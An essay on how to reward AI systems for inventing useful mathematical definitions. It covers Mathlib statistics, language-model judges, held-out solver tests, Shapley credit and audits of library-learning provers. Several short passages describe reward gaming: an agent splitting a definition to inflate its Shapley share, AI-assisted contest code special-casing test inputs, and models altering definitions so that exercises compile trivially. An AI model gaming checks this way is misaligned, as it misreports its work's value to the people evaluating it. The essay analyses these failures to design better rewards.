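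The result for usage is less surprising than it looks, because a main result is often what the rest of its file builds toward, and Li and colleagues' figures show how many such results nothing else uses. The label also reflects what the contributors thought worth announcing, which isn't the same as what turned out to matter.

### The same test on definitions

The results are different for definitions. Mathlib's documentation lists 2,735 of its 43,306 human-written definitions as main definitions. Gangloff computed the same features for them, treating a definition's type as its statement and the defining expression as its proof.

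| AUROC for predicting the documentation's choices | Theorems | Definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Ex-ante features | 0.783 | 0.609 |
| Usage features | 0.581 | 0.677 |
| Both together | 0.783 | 0.682 |
| Language-model judge | 0.759 | 0.549 |
| Both, with weights learned on theorems | | 0.522 |

Usage is the best single method, and once it is known, the form of a definition adds almost nothing. Weights learned on theorems are practically useless for definitions. The weight on usage is 0.02 when learned on theorems, compared with 0.69 when learned on definitions, and the weights for novelty and for drawing on several subfields change sign. A developer who trained a reward on famous theorems and applied it to new concepts would reward them almost at random.

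Gangloff also used Mathlib's history to test whether the form of a definition predicts its later use. For 7,577 definitions that existed on 1 July 2024, Gangloff counted how often their names appeared then and about two years later. In predicting which definitions would be among the 10% with the most uses, adding the ex-ante features to a model that already included the 2024 count changed the AUROC by −0.002. In predicting which would be among the 10% whose use grew most, the features added 0.013, with an interval that includes zero.

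The growth test is the fairer of the two, because a definition with many uses in 2024 will probably still have most of them later. But neither test covers new definitions with no uses, which matter most for a reward. By July 2024 the form of the tested definitions may already have influenced how many uses they had, so a model given the count already has that information. The tests therefore show that form helps little in predicting a definition's later use once its earlier use is known, but they are weaker evidence that form is no help when the definition is new.

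Gangloff concludes that theorems are valued for their content and definitions for what they enable, and that only the value of definitions needs hindsight to judge. The contrast is strong, but the claim about hindsight goes further than the data. Contributors normally write the documentation along with the file, so they often pick out the main definitions before most of the later uses exist. They evidently know something that the features don't capture, perhaps how they plan to use the definition. The usage count also includes uses within the same file, where a main definition is bound to be common. Being mentioned in the documentation may also lead people to use a definition.

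The study of definitions is also limited to one library and one kind of label, while the results for theorems come from several. Gangloff chose the features by hand, mostly with theorems in mind, and says that a more systematic search might find better ones. The judge was Qwen2.5-32B, a model from 2024, and its prompt was written for theorems, with a scale running from a routine technical lemma to a famous landmark theorem. A model from late 2026 with a prompt about definitions might do much better than 0.549. Usage itself is only a moderate predictor, since at 0.677 it ranks the wrong definition first in about one pair in three.

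Choosing the exact wording is harder still. Gangloff had a language model write close variants of 1,467 theorems, such as special cases and generalisations, and kept those that a prover could prove. A model that used the features without the surrounding text ranked the original first in 33% of the groups, compared with 21% by chance. It did no better than chance on kinds of variant it hadn't trained on. Definitions often depend on a choice between close variants, as with Artin's change to the coverings in étale cohomology.

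### Human and model judges

Perhaps a knowledgeable judge can recognise a good definition in advance if simple features aren't enough, though experts have a mixed record. In 1958, for example, Serre had doubts about the coverings that convinced Grothendieck.

Pedro Quaresma and Pierluigi Graziani surveyed experts on what makes a geometry theorem interesting. *Considerations on Approaches and Metrics in Automated Theorem Generation/Finding in Geometry* (2024) describes their plan to ask people for a theorem they found interesting and at least five adjectives that explained why. Gangloff summarises the six qualities they reported in 2026: simplicity and clarity, surprise, conceptual depth, usefulness, aesthetic value, and historical or pedagogical relevance. A judge could rate clarity or surprise as soon as someone states a theorem, but usefulness and historical relevance mostly come later.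 The list is a good description of what experts say they care about, but it provides no way to weigh a clear but useless idea against an ugly but useful one.

Language models can imitate people's average ratings fairly well. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people recruited online to rate how interesting they found school competition problems, from 0 to 100, and had 12 models do the same. The models' average ratings accounted for between 48% and 78% of the variation in the human averages, depending on the model. When the human group was split in half, one half's average ratings accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's, so the best models predicted the human averages about as well as other people's ratings did.

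The averages hide differences that would matter in a reward. People's ratings varied much more than repeated answers from a single model, although a mixture of four models matched the human spread well. The models' ratings of interest also tended to follow their ratings of difficulty too closely. A person's difficulty ratings accounted for 47% of the variation in their interest ratings on average, compared with at least 90% for the reasoning models. A reward based on such ratings would encourage complicated definitions, and the one-line colouring of the chessboard would probably score badly.

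Models were also much worse at judging problems that other models had written. The best model's ratings had a correlation of only 0.336 with human ratings, which was not statistically significant. This is a serious problem for training, where a judge would see almost only work by models. But the evidence is thin. Mishra and colleagues used a small set of competition problems, raters who weren't research mathematicians, and models that are now more than a year old, and they didn't test definitions.

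Gangloff's results for theorems are more encouraging. The judge gave each theorem a digit from 0 to 9, and Gangloff averaged the digits by their probabilities, so a 60% probability of 3 and a 40% probability of 4 gives a score of 3.4. Combining the judge with the ex-ante features raised the AUROC from 0.783 to 0.813. The judge also did slightly better on papers that appeared after its release than on older ones, so its success wasn't just due to recalling which results had become famous. Its clearest lead over the features was on curated lists, where it helps to know what people teach and survey. People don't yet teach or survey a new definition, which may be one reason the judge did so poorly on definitions.

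Several research systems already let language-model critics decide what to pursue. *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (2026) includes the instructions for one such critic. The critic can search the literature and run calculations. It raises objections to a conjecture, and a single blocking objection stops work on it. It also scores the conjecture from 1 to 3 for interest, ambition and the need for new mechanisms, where a 3 for mechanisms means that a proof would take fundamentally new ideas. This last score comes close to measuring whether a problem calls for new theory, but it rates the problem, so a definition that supplied the new ideas would need a separate score.

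*Moonshine* (2026) describes an agent that develops conjectures and, according to Gangloff, also uses critics to assess their research value. One project started from the Jacobian conjecture, a classical problem about when one can undo a polynomial map with another polynomial map. The agent formulated and explored a version for a class of neural networks rather than attacking the original directly. In *MECA* (2026), critics challenge a conjecture while the system is still working out its assumptions and possible proofs. The evaluation checks whether the system can arrive at the conclusion of an article it hasn't seen, and whether separate attempts can prove or refute its conjectures. This is a sensible test of the whole system, but it doesn't measure whether the critics can tell a valuable idea from a merely plausible one. Critics that can't would steer the agent towards whatever sounds important.

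### Paying later

Gangloff proposes giving a new definition a trial period, in which the agent tries it out in new statements and proofs and then rates it by how useful it was. As a reward, this might work as follows:

1. The system writes a definition, and Lean checks that it is well formed. The system earns nothing yet.
2. The definition goes into the library on probation, with a record of when and how the system wrote it.
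3. For a set number of problems, the prover is free to use the definition or ignore it.
4. At the end, a program counts the uses in proofs of statements that the system didn't choose for itself. It pays for those, and removes definitions that have none.

Parts of this already exist for theorems. *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (2026) describes an agent that at first can only introduce one of three axioms or apply a rule of inference. At the end of each round, it picks out the useful theorems it has found and adds each one as a new action. *DreamProver* also merges and prunes its lemmas as it goes. In *ProofEvolve*, a library of only 1,000 of the prover's own earlier proofs raised its success on competition-style theorems by 3.3 percentage points. Nobody had to judge in advance which of those proofs would be worth keeping.

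A longer probation discards fewer good definitions but leaves more definitions on probation at once. Suppose a good definition is useful in one problem out of every hundred. A probation of 100 problems would discard about 37% of good definitions because they had not yet been used, while one of 500 problems would discard less than 1%. But if the system writes ten definitions for every 100 problems, the longer probation keeps 50 of them on probation at any time instead of ten.

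Keeping every definition makes the prover's work harder, since each one adds options to its search. A trained prover ignores most of these options, but it has to learn which ones. The agent in *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery* trains a new network after every round because the set of actions has changed. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) raises the same concern about a library of results in numerical analysis. An agent that hasn't learned the library has to search it, decide whether each result is relevant and work out how to apply it, which could take more effort than the library saves.

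Waiting also slows learning. Until the reward arrives, it can't teach the model to write more definitions that will turn out well and fewer that won't. By the time it does arrive, training has changed the model many times, and the reward is for a definition the current version might never have written. A developer could give a small early reward based on a judge's opinion and adjust the total later, much like reward shaping. With a judge at 0.549, the early reward would have to be very small.

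A trial can also give a misleading result because the prover hasn't learned to use the definition. It may fail to use a good concept for hundreds of problems because its training contained no examples of it. Mathematicians have the same difficulty. About three years passed before Artin took up étale cohomology, so a library that deleted definitions after two years without use would have lost it. Moving unused definitions to an archive would be safer and would still keep the prover's search small, but somebody would then need a reason to look there.

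## Testing a definition by what it lets another solver prove

A researcher can test a set of new definitions by freezing them, giving them to a separate solver, and checking whether it solves more problems with them than without them. This can give an answer sooner than a trial period, in which a definition gets no reward until enough later problems have come along. The researcher also doesn't need a theory of what a good definition looks like.

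### Comparing a solver with and without the definitions

Let L be the existing library and D the new definitions, along with the basic lemmas about them. Let S(L, B) be the number of test problems that a solver can expect to solve with library L and B units of computation per problem. The problems are held out, meaning that the system that wrote D has never seen them. The value of D is then

V(D) = S(L + D, B) − S(L, B) − λ·c(D),

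where c(D) is the computation it takes to learn the definitions and λ is the number of problems the solver could have solved with each of those units instead.

Suppose the solver has 50 units for each of 100 problems. It solves 30 problems without the definitions and 42 with them, but reading the definitions takes 2 more units per problem, or 200 in total. Without the definitions, 5,000 units solved 30 problems, so at that rate 200 units would solve about 1.2 problems. The definitions are therefore worth 42 − 30 − 1.2 = 10.8 problems.

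V(D) can be positive only if the solver's computation is limited. A legitimate definition makes nothing new provable in the old language, so a solver with unlimited time would solve the same problems with or without it. V(D) also depends on how much computation the solver is allowed. For example, the new variables for the chessboard would add nothing on boards small enough to solve without them, but a lot on 100-by-100 boards.

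This test is harder to cheat than a usage count. Trivial theorems about the useless chessboard colouring would raise its usage count, but they wouldn't help another solver prove held-out theorems. The colouring would get a slightly negative score because the solver would spend effort reading it. Using a separate solver also shows that the value lies in the written definition rather than in the inventing system's weights.

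But the test needs a lot of attempts. With one attempt per problem, the difference in the example could have a standard error of up to 6.7 problems from chance alone, so even a gain of 12 could be less than two standard errors.

### Dividing the credit among definitions

The formula gives a value for the whole set, but training a system to write better definitions requires a value for each definition. Suppose two definitions together let the solver prove 10 more problems, and neither alone lets it prove any more. If a researcher removes each definition separately from the full set, the solver loses all 10 problems each time, so each definition gets credit for 10 and the total is 20. If the researcher instead adds each definition separately to the old library, neither gets any credit.

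The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages what each definition adds over every order in which the definitions could be added. Here there are two orders. In each, the first definition adds nothing and the second adds 10, so each definition averages 5. The simpler rules fail in the opposite way when either definition alone is enough to make the problems solvable.

| Rule | Both definitions needed | Either definition enough |
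|---|---|---|
| Remove one at a time | 10 each | 0 each |
| Add one at a time | 0 each | 10 each |
| Shapley value | 5 each | 5 each |

Shapley credits always add up to the value of the whole set, but an agent can still manipulate its share. If it splits its definition into two parts that are useless separately, the 10 problems need three definitions instead of two. Each definition gets 3.3, and because the agent holds two of them, its share rises from 5 to 6.7.

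The Shapley value also takes far more computation. Twenty definitions have 1,048,576 possible subsets. A researcher could instead sample 100 random orders and add the definitions one by one in each, testing about 2,000 libraries. Making three attempts at each of 60 problems with each library would take about 360,000 attempts, too many to repeat after every training step.

### DreamCoder and LEGO-Prover

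The nearest working systems are library learners, which build up a stock of reusable parts while they solve problems. *DreamCoder* (2020) describes an influential one by Kevin Ellis and colleagues. It writes short programs for tasks such as editing text or drawing a figure, and it repeats a cycle of three phases:

1. In the wake phase, it searches for programs that solve the tasks, using the functions in its library.
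2. In the abstraction phase, it looks for fragments that its solutions share and adds the best ones to the library as new functions.
3. In the dreaming phase, it makes up practice tasks by combining functions from the library, and trains a neural network to guess which functions a task needs.

DreamCoder invents definitions in its second phase. According to *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (2024), it first considers every way of rewriting its solutions in up to three steps, because two programs may share an idea without sharing any text. It then keeps the fragments that most reduce the total length. On drawing tasks, it learned one function for drawing a polygon with any number of sides and another for repeating any figure around a centre. The second function is fairly abstract because it takes another function as its input.

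The neural network narrows the search, which makes up for the extra options a larger library adds. DreamCoder therefore learns to use its new concepts as well as to invent them. But it still chooses concepts by how much they shorten old solutions, and the system that chooses them is also the one that uses them.

LEGO-Prover, by Haiming Wang and colleagues, brought library learning to formal proving with language models. It turns proofs written in English into proofs for Isabelle, a proof checker similar to Lean. A group of processes called the prover breaks each proof into steps, proposes lemmas that might help, and retrieves relevant lemmas from the library before writing the formal proof. A second group, the evolver, proves the proposed lemmas and rewrites old ones to make them more useful. Wang and colleagues reported record results on a set of competition problems and attributed the results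 to the growing library.

### What the audits found

Ian Berlot-Attwell, Frank Rudzicz and Xujie Si checked whether LEGO-Prover reused its lemmas. In *Library Learning Doesn't*, they searched the published records of 495 solved problems for the text of each lemma given to the prover. They counted a lemma as reused once if it appeared in two solutions. LEGO-Prover had learned more than 20,000 lemmas, and 1,233 of them reached the prover in a successful attempt. Only one of those 1,233 was reused, and it was reused once. When they searched for the lemmas' names instead, to allow for small edits, the number rose to six.

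They also audited TroVE, which writes Python functions to answer mathematical word problems. Across 3,201 questions, it kept 15 functions and reused two of them, a test for perfect squares and a test for primes, in a total of three correct answers.

The audit then tested both systems without reuse. LEGO-Prover solved only one problem fewer when each problem had a separate library, although this test covered just 12 problems. TroVE improved on three of the four subjects tested when it could no longer import from its library, with accuracy on number theory rising from 25.8% to 29.0%. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suggested that LEGO-Prover's gains came from correcting its own failed steps, and TroVE's from taking a majority vote among many answers.

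*LEGO-Prover* argued that a lemma can also help as an example to imitate. *LLM Library Learning Fails* tested this by measuring the share of a lemma's words that must be deleted or replaced before the rest appear, in order, in a solution. A ten-word lemma with eight words in the right order would score 0.2. Lemmas given to the prover resembled one solution more closely than other lemmas did. But they were no more likely to resemble two, so each lemma seemed to help only with the problem it was written for.

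The follow-up found that extra computation was a simpler explanation for LEGO-Prover's gains. Earlier comparisons had given it the same number of attempts as Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler method with no library, but each LEGO-Prover attempt used about six times as much computation, and 14 times as much with o3-mini. The table shows the share of problems solved.

| Model and test set | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover, equal attempts | LEGO-Prover, equal computation |
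|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, all problems | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o, a fifth of the problems | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| o3-mini, a tenth of the problems | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |

With equal computation, the library's apparent advantage disappears. This is good evidence against these two systems, but weaker evidence against library learning in general. The models are old, and Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that TroVE's questions were too varied to benefit from shared functions beyond those in standard Python libraries.

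### Tests on Lean libraries in 2026

Newer systems do better, at least with lemmas. *DreamProver* describes a Lean prover that borrows DreamCoder's cycle. The prover attempts training problems, groups similar intermediate results, asks a language model for a general lemma that covers each group, and drops lemmas that go unused. On 154 inequality problems it hadn't trained on, it solved 104 with its library of 41 lemmas and 55 with no library. Without the grouping and repeated refinement, the library grew too large to search well, and the system solved only 53, slightly fewer than with no library.

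On average across three areas of mathematics, 58% of DreamProver's lemmas appeared in proofs of new problems. Among lemmas used at least once, those about inequalities were used 2.7 times on average, compared with 1.3 in number theory and 1.2 in combinatorics. DreamProver also used about half as many tokens per test problem as Hilbert, a rival system, but that comparison leaves out the work of building its lemma library.

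*Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* contains the closest match to the formula, a test of VSCL, a large AI-written Lean library for numerical analysis. The researchers had the model GPT-6 Sol prove 60 statements from 54 research papers, each three times with the library and three times without it. All 360 attempts succeeded, so counting solved problems would have put the library's value at zero. They compared the resources used instead.

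| Substantial library results that apply | Tasks | Change in time | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | +2.6% | +10.5% |
| One | 20 | −56.8% | −38.8% |
| Two or more | 10 | −61.8% | −56.7% |

The first row directly measures the overhead a library adds for a solver when it doesn't help. The other two show that a relevant library can save a current model about half its work. But most of VSCL restates textbooks, and both versions of each task included the definitions needed to state it, so the savings came from stored theorems rather than new concepts.

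Measuring how often a library reuses its own items is a poor substitute for testing whether they help another solver. About 75% of the items in VSCL's largest part are used by some other item in the library, yet on 27 of the 60 tasks the model's proofs used nothing from VSCL. *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) measured reuse within four other AI-written libraries. In two of them, at least half of the text belongs to items used exactly once, compared with 31% in Mathlib. The AI-written libraries also mark 14% to 37% of their items as private, compared with 1% in Mathlib. Other files can't use private items, so a private definition can't help a second solver.

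None of these tests separates definitions from lemmas, although AI systems may need the most help with definitions. *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (2026), an expert review of Lean code written by an AI agent, calls definitions the weakest point. The agent wrote dozens of narrow and often unnecessary ones. If a definition isn't general enough, later users have to relate it to the version they need and transfer every theorem to that version. A held-out test would detect this flaw only if some of its problems needed the more general version.

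*AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) is a promising source of problems for testing definitions. It has 341 theorems from 24 advanced sources, and Mathlib lacks much of the theory they need. Agents have to build the missing definitions and lemmas themselves, and success depends more on this than on the area of mathematics. A researcher could take the definitions one agent writes for some of a source's theorems and give them to another agent to use on the rest.

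### Shortening proofs as a reason

One of Barkeshli and colleagues' criteria for a discovering agent is that it give reasons for the results it selects, such as how much those results shorten other proofs. One of the two measures they offer, efficiency, is the proof-to-statement ratio calculated with the simplest proof instead of the actual one. An agent can't raise this ratio by padding a proof, but finding the simplest proof is usually impractical.

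The utility of a definition A for a body of work P is

U(A) = cost(P) − cost(A) − cost(P rewritten with A).

If the existing proofs take 1,000 symbols, the definition takes 20, and the proofs take 900 after rewriting, the utility is 80. This measure generalises the earlier formula for what a name saves and shares its weakness of counting only proofs that already exist. Barkeshli and colleagues partly correct for this by saying that a ranking by utility counts as a reason only to the extent that the measure is well founded and improves the system's ability to prove theorems. The held-out test could check for that improvement by comparing a solver that has the top-ranked definitions with one that has the same number chosen at random.

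They also had three language models grade existing systems on the criteria. Two of the models judged that FERMAT gives reasons for its selections, and the third judged that it partly does. But FERMAT's reasons are scores that it learned by rediscovering listed concepts, and nobody has checked whether those scores pick out concepts that help another solver.

### What the solver already knows

The test assumes that the solver doesn't already know the definitions being tested. A language model that has read about the mutilated chessboard will colour the squares whether or not anyone gives it the definition, so the colouring would appear worthless. A researcher who tested the definition of a group or a prime number on a current model would have the same problem.

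DreamProver's results may partly reflect this. The library nearly doubled the number of inequalities DreamProver solved, but its lemmas are typically well-known theorems that were probably in the underlying models' training data. Some of the gain probably came from giving the model the right theorem at the right time, which is useful but isn't what a reward for new concepts should measure.

A prover's training can also bias the test against a new definition. *TaoBench* (Taylor, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes 150 exercises from a Lean version of Terence Tao's analysis textbook, which builds many of its concepts from scratch, and restates them with Mathlib's definitions. The two versions are mathematically equivalent, but specialised provers' solve rates averaged about 26 percentage points lower on Tao's version. GPT-5.1, a general model, solved 52% of the exercises in Tao's version and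 65% in Mathlib's. Taylor and colleagues attribute the gap to unfamiliar definitions, but some of it may arise because Mathlib includes many results about its own definitions, while Tao's version included only what each statement needed.

The benefit of seeing the definitions also varied widely between solvers. When Taylor and colleagues left Tao's definitions out of the prompt, the number of exercises the largest prover solved fell from 74 to 46, while another prover's total fell only from 33 to 30. A reward based on either solver alone would partly measure that solver's ability to use definitions in its prompt.

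A researcher could train the solver on the new definitions first and include that work in c(D). This would judge unfamiliar concepts more fairly, but it would make every test much slower. For concepts the solver already knows, the researcher could use a model trained only on mathematics from before a certain date. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest such a model for comparing an AI's discoveries with the ones people later made. Researchers could also use it to test historical definitions, whose later value is known, although an earlier date would leave less text to train on.

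### Which problems to test

The choice of problems can determine whether a library appears to save tokens. VSCL chose papers to match its library's subject, and half of its tasks could use at least one of the library's substantial results. If every task would take the same number of tokens without the library, this mix gives an average saving of 17%. If instead 54 of the 60 tasks had no applicable result, four had one and two had several, the same percentage changes for each group would give an average increase in token use of 5%.

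A count of solved problems also doesn't reflect how much each problem matters. Gangloff gave a small prover up to three lemmas from the known proof of each theorem as hints, which raised its overall success rate from 13.2% to 22.8%. The improvement was 8.6 percentage points for theorems that mathematicians single out and 10.6 for theorems chosen at random. A definition could therefore score well by helping to prove many unimportant results. Weighting problems by importance would fix this, but someone has to choose the weights.

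If developers reuse the same problems to train a system, it will learn to exploit them. The VSCL researchers saw this when they audited a programming contest for fast matrix routines, in which some entrants relied on AI agents. The top five entries passed every official check, but all failed on new inputs from the contest's own generator. Four contained special code for the kinds of input that the generator produces. A reward for definitions would therefore also need a steady supply of new problems.

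The problems must also not depend on the definitions being tested. When Taylor and colleagues asked language models to prepare Tao's exercises, a model could get a statement to compile by changing a definition. For example, it could define every sequence as a Cauchy sequence (one whose terms get arbitrarily close together). Proving that a particular sequence is Cauchy would then be trivial.

This rule limits the test to questions that people could already ask, so it misses the new questions that a theory opens, just as a proof reward on a fixed list does. Translating those questions into the old language for the solver without the definitions would make them far too long to read. Giving both solvers the definitions, as in VSCL, keeps the questions readable, but the comparison then no longer tests those definitions.

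Barkeshli and colleagues seem to accept that one test isn't enough. They would credit a concept either for helping to solve an open problem or for opening new directions and so being used often later. A held-out test can measure the first kind of value quickly, but measuring the second still requires waiting.

### Would schemes have passed?

Suppose someone had given Grothendieck's definition of schemes, as it stood around 1960, to a capable solver that knew only the mathematics of the time. If the test problems had been the Weil conjectures, schemes would probably have failed, because the proofs that used them also needed étale cohomology, which did not exist yet. V(D) would then have been negative, because the solver would have had about a thousand pages to learn and would have solved no conjectures.

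Dividing the credit differently would not have helped at the time. Suppose Deligne's two points required all three of schemes, étale cohomology and his own argument. The Shapley value would then give schemes two thirds of a point, but nobody could have calculated this before 1974, when all three first existed.

Freezing the definitions would also have caused trouble, because a test of frozen definitions covers only one version of an idea, and this idea was still changing. Krull's earlier version had no sheaves and would probably have done worse. For étale cohomology, the test would have used Grothendieck's first choice of coverings rather than the better one Artin found later.

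Schemes would have had a better chance on a long list of ordinary questions in algebraic geometry, because the work of learning them would have been spread over many problems. Geometers had in fact adopted them by 1962. Schemes would have done best on a list with many questions about families of varieties, since the definition treats a family and a single variety in the same way. But whoever wrote that list would already have had a good idea of what schemes were for.

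## How mathematicians give credit for concepts

Mathematicians can evidently recognise a valuable concept without a controlled test, as geometers did when they adopted schemes. But by several accounts they give jobs and prizes mainly for theorems, and AI developers have also made theorems their target. Tao (2026), in *Math 2.0*, the slides for a public lecture at Caltech, gives three reasons for this choice: people can check proofs objectively, finding a proof needs no laboratory, and a model can learn from a large and reliable written record. Definitions share the last two advantages, but people can't check them objectively.

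### Bessis's definitions and his theorem

In his April 2026 essay *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis argues that mathematicians create value by introducing concepts but earn their living by proving theorems. By his account, the profession's unwritten rules are that a definition is worth nothing, explaining other people's work counts against you, and the best jobs go to whoever proves the hardest theorems.

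Bessis's main example is his own career. About two decades ago he wrote a preprint on Garside categories, which generalise a method for calculating with braids. Much of the groundwork was rewriting a dozen or so classical papers with slightly more general axioms. Theorem 0.5, one of the preprint's main results, took only a few pages to prove. The hard part was sensing that some such theorem should exist and finding a framework in which it was easy to state. Bessis considers Definitions 2.4 and 9.3 the real innovation. He never submitted the preprint to a journal because it still needed hundreds of pages of routine detail.

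He then used Definition 9.3 in another preprint to settle the classical K(π,1) conjecture for finite complex reflection groups. If you remove one point from a plane, a loop around the hole can't shrink to a point, but any sphere pressed into the plane can. If you remove one point from three-dimensional space, a sphere around the hole can't shrink to a point. In a K(π,1) space, as in the punctured plane, only loops can fail to shrink. The conjecture says that removing all the mirrors of such a reflection group from its complex space leaves a K(π,1) space.

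Bessis made his name with that theorem, yet he calls the David who proved it "a social parasite" of the David who wrote the definitions, whom he considers a much better mathematician. This is his view of his own work, but other people's use of the definitions supports it. The unpublished preprint has dozens of citations, and a 700-page book on Garside theory adopted its language. Counting uses would therefore have given the definitions some credit, though only after years.

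Bessis also discovered that Definition 9.3 was essentially equivalent to a known construction in algebraic K-theory, a distant branch of mathematics. He might have received nothing for the definition under a reward for novelty, although it was new to his subject and solved a problem there.

His claim that definitions earn nothing is too strong. Gowers wrote that theory-builders have more prestige than problem-solvers, and a mathematics professor who commented on the essay didn't recognise its unwritten rules among colleagues. But a mathematician with 45 years' experience writes in CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'* that prestige has shifted over the past century from understanding towards solutions and proofs. All these accounts rely on experience rather than a count of jobs or prizes. They are easier to reconcile if the theory-builders with the most prestige have usually also proved a famous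 theorem. Grothendieck, for instance, first became famous for his Riemann–Roch theorem.

### Thurston on proof and progress

William Thurston, who won a Fields Medal in 1982, made a similar argument in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994). In a passage that Bessis quotes, Thurston denied that mathematicians are trying to meet a quota of definitions, theorems and proofs. He wrote that their success depends on whether their work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about mathematics". Since his list includes definitions, rewarding each new definition would, by his standard, be as misguided as rewarding each new theorem.

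Thurston had seen how credit for theorems can harm a subject. Early in his career he proved a series of major results about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers, and wrote them up in a style that few people could follow. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were leaving the field and advising others to stay out because they thought he was exhausting it, though he disagreed. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into explaining the background and ways of thinking that other people needed to join in.

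Bessis had a similar experience on a smaller scale. He announced what he considers his best theorem in a remark on the last slide of a conference talk, and never wrote out the proof. He had hoped someone younger would develop it into a theory. He now thinks claiming the result removed the incentive, since whoever did the work would no longer get credit for the theorem.

### What a hard theorem used to show

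The arrangement lasted because theorems were good evidence of good concepts. Bessis compares a solved conjecture to a cryptographic proof, which is hard to produce but easy to check. To prove a difficult theorem, people usually had to develop better concepts first. A committee that rewarded the theorem therefore usually rewarded the person who had created the concepts, without having to judge the concepts directly.

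Suppose that one new framework in ten is good, and that a good framework has a 20% chance of leading its author to a proof of a famous conjecture within ten years. A bad one has a 0.5% chance, because its author might find a proof some other way. Out of 1,000 frameworks, the 100 good ones would lead to 20 proofs on average, and the 900 bad ones to 4.5. A committee that sees such a proof can therefore raise its estimate that the framework is good from 10% to about 82%, even if none of its members understand the framework.

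With the same numbers, 80 of the 100 good frameworks lead to no famous proof within ten years, so their creators get no credit. Theorem credit was better at avoiding rewards for bad concepts than at rewarding good ones. It also depended on the same person developing the concept and proving the theorem, as Bessis did.

### When proofs become cheap

Now suppose that AI can prove most famous conjectures using whichever framework a researcher prefers. If 90% of good frameworks and 80% of bad ones come with a famous proof, then among 1,000 frameworks, 90 of the 100 good ones and 720 of the 900 bad ones have one. A proof then raises the committee's estimate that a framework is good from 10% to only 11%.

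Mathematics hasn't reached that point, but it has moved quickly in that direction. The First Proof project gives AI systems unpublished research problems and has experts grade the answers. According to Hindustan Times' *As AI cracks hard Math, how will my son's generation thrive?*, the top systems solved a few of the problems in February 2026, six or seven out of ten in June, and nine out of ten in October. Bessis had imagined a laboratory producing a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a year, though he didn't expect exactly that. Seven months after his essay, Anthropic's proof ran to about 17 million lines. Tao points out that most problems at the frontier remain unsolved even with enormous computation, so a theorem beyond the reach of AI is still good evidence. But fewer theorems are now beyond AI's reach and still within human reach, and a committee may no longer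 learn much from a result that would have impressed it in 2025.

A correct solution no longer always comes with a useful idea. *Μαθηματικά και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, 2026), a Greek summary of a Guardian article, reports two examples from Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney. Both involve Levent Alpöge, who later proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. In July he used AI to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Mathematicians understood it quickly, and it showed that they had been approaching the problem in the wrong way. A month later there was huge progress on Hadamard matrices, which are grids of 1s and −1s with every two rows at right angles, but no indication of how anyone had achieved it. A scoring system that counted theorems would not give the first kind of result more credit than the second.

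The mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted by Bessis, saw the same difference in the first round of First Proof. People often invented useful objects and terminology while solving a problem, whereas the models usually "just plow ahead". That was in February, so it is weak evidence about December's models.

Making proofs easier to produce also changes who gets the credit. Bessis calls the value of unnoticed connections between existing papers "the Overhang". An AI model trained on the whole literature is unusually good at finding such connections. If Bessis had posted Definition 9.3 today, a model might have used it to prove his conjecture before he could. The definition would have been just as valuable, but he would have lost the theorem that earned him credit for it. Mathematicians who expect this have a reason to keep a good definition private until they have proved something with it.

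The reward for reworking a proof after it has been formalised can also disappear. Mathlib contributors had spent years formalising the sphere-packing theorems for which Maryna Viazovska won a Fields Medal. According to Bessis, the company Math Inc joined their effort, used its insights, and then went silent until it announced a complete formal proof of about 200,000 lines. Someone still has to turn this proof into general, reusable library mathematics. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich, whom Bessis quotes, calls that work canonization and says it often changes the definitions. It is close to theory-building, but Bessis says it earns little recognition once someone else has claimed the first formalisation.

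The controlled tests described earlier could recover some of the lost evidence, because they evaluate the framework itself and don't require its author to prove the famous theorem first.

### The case for theorem credit

Tao observes that mathematicians disagree about which kinds of mathematics are interesting but broadly agree on what counts as a correct and complete proof. Giving credit for theorems lets them allocate jobs without agreeing on which kinds are interesting. If they rewarded definitions directly, a committee of geometers and combinatorialists would have to agree on the value of a concept that only the geometers use.

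Credit for theorems is especially important for people without influential friends. In 2013 Yitang Zhang was a little-known lecturer at the University of New Hampshire when he proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. The *Annals of Mathematics* accepted the paper within weeks, because referees could check the proof regardless of who wrote it. If he had instead submitted a new definition and claimed that it would eventually be useful, the referees would have had much less to check and more reason to rely on his reputation. Even Bessis says that theorem credit makes decisions less arbitrary and helps guard against nepotism.

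The demand for theorems also keeps abstraction in check. Without some demand for results, a school of mathematicians could go on rewarding one another for definitions that nobody else needs. In 1964 the number theorist Carl Ludwig Siegel wrote to Louis Mordell to complain about a book by Serge Lang, which had recast parts of number theory, including Siegel's own work, in the new abstract style. Siegel feared that mathematics would perish before the end of the century if nobody stopped this trend towards senseless abstraction, which he called the "theory of the empty set".

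In 1983 Gerd Faltings proved Mordell's famous conjecture about polynomial equations, using the abstract geometry that Siegel distrusted. Siegel was a great mathematician, yet his opinion was a poor guide to the value of these concepts. The case favours theorem credit in one respect, because the theorem was better evidence against his complaint than any argument about style could have been. But Faltings's proof came 19 years after Siegel's letter, so a committee in 1964 couldn't have used it.

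Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, says he cares most about definitions. In a passage that Bessis quotes, he describes working on diamonds, a kind of geometric object he introduced. Finding a good name took several months or perhaps a year, and finding the correct definition took another two or three years. Finding the definitions was by far the hardest part of the paper, harder than the proofs. But he thinks that nobody can find the right definitions by pure thought, and that one has to look for problems where progress requires a new concept. A credit system that ignored problems altogether would remove this guide to finding definitions.

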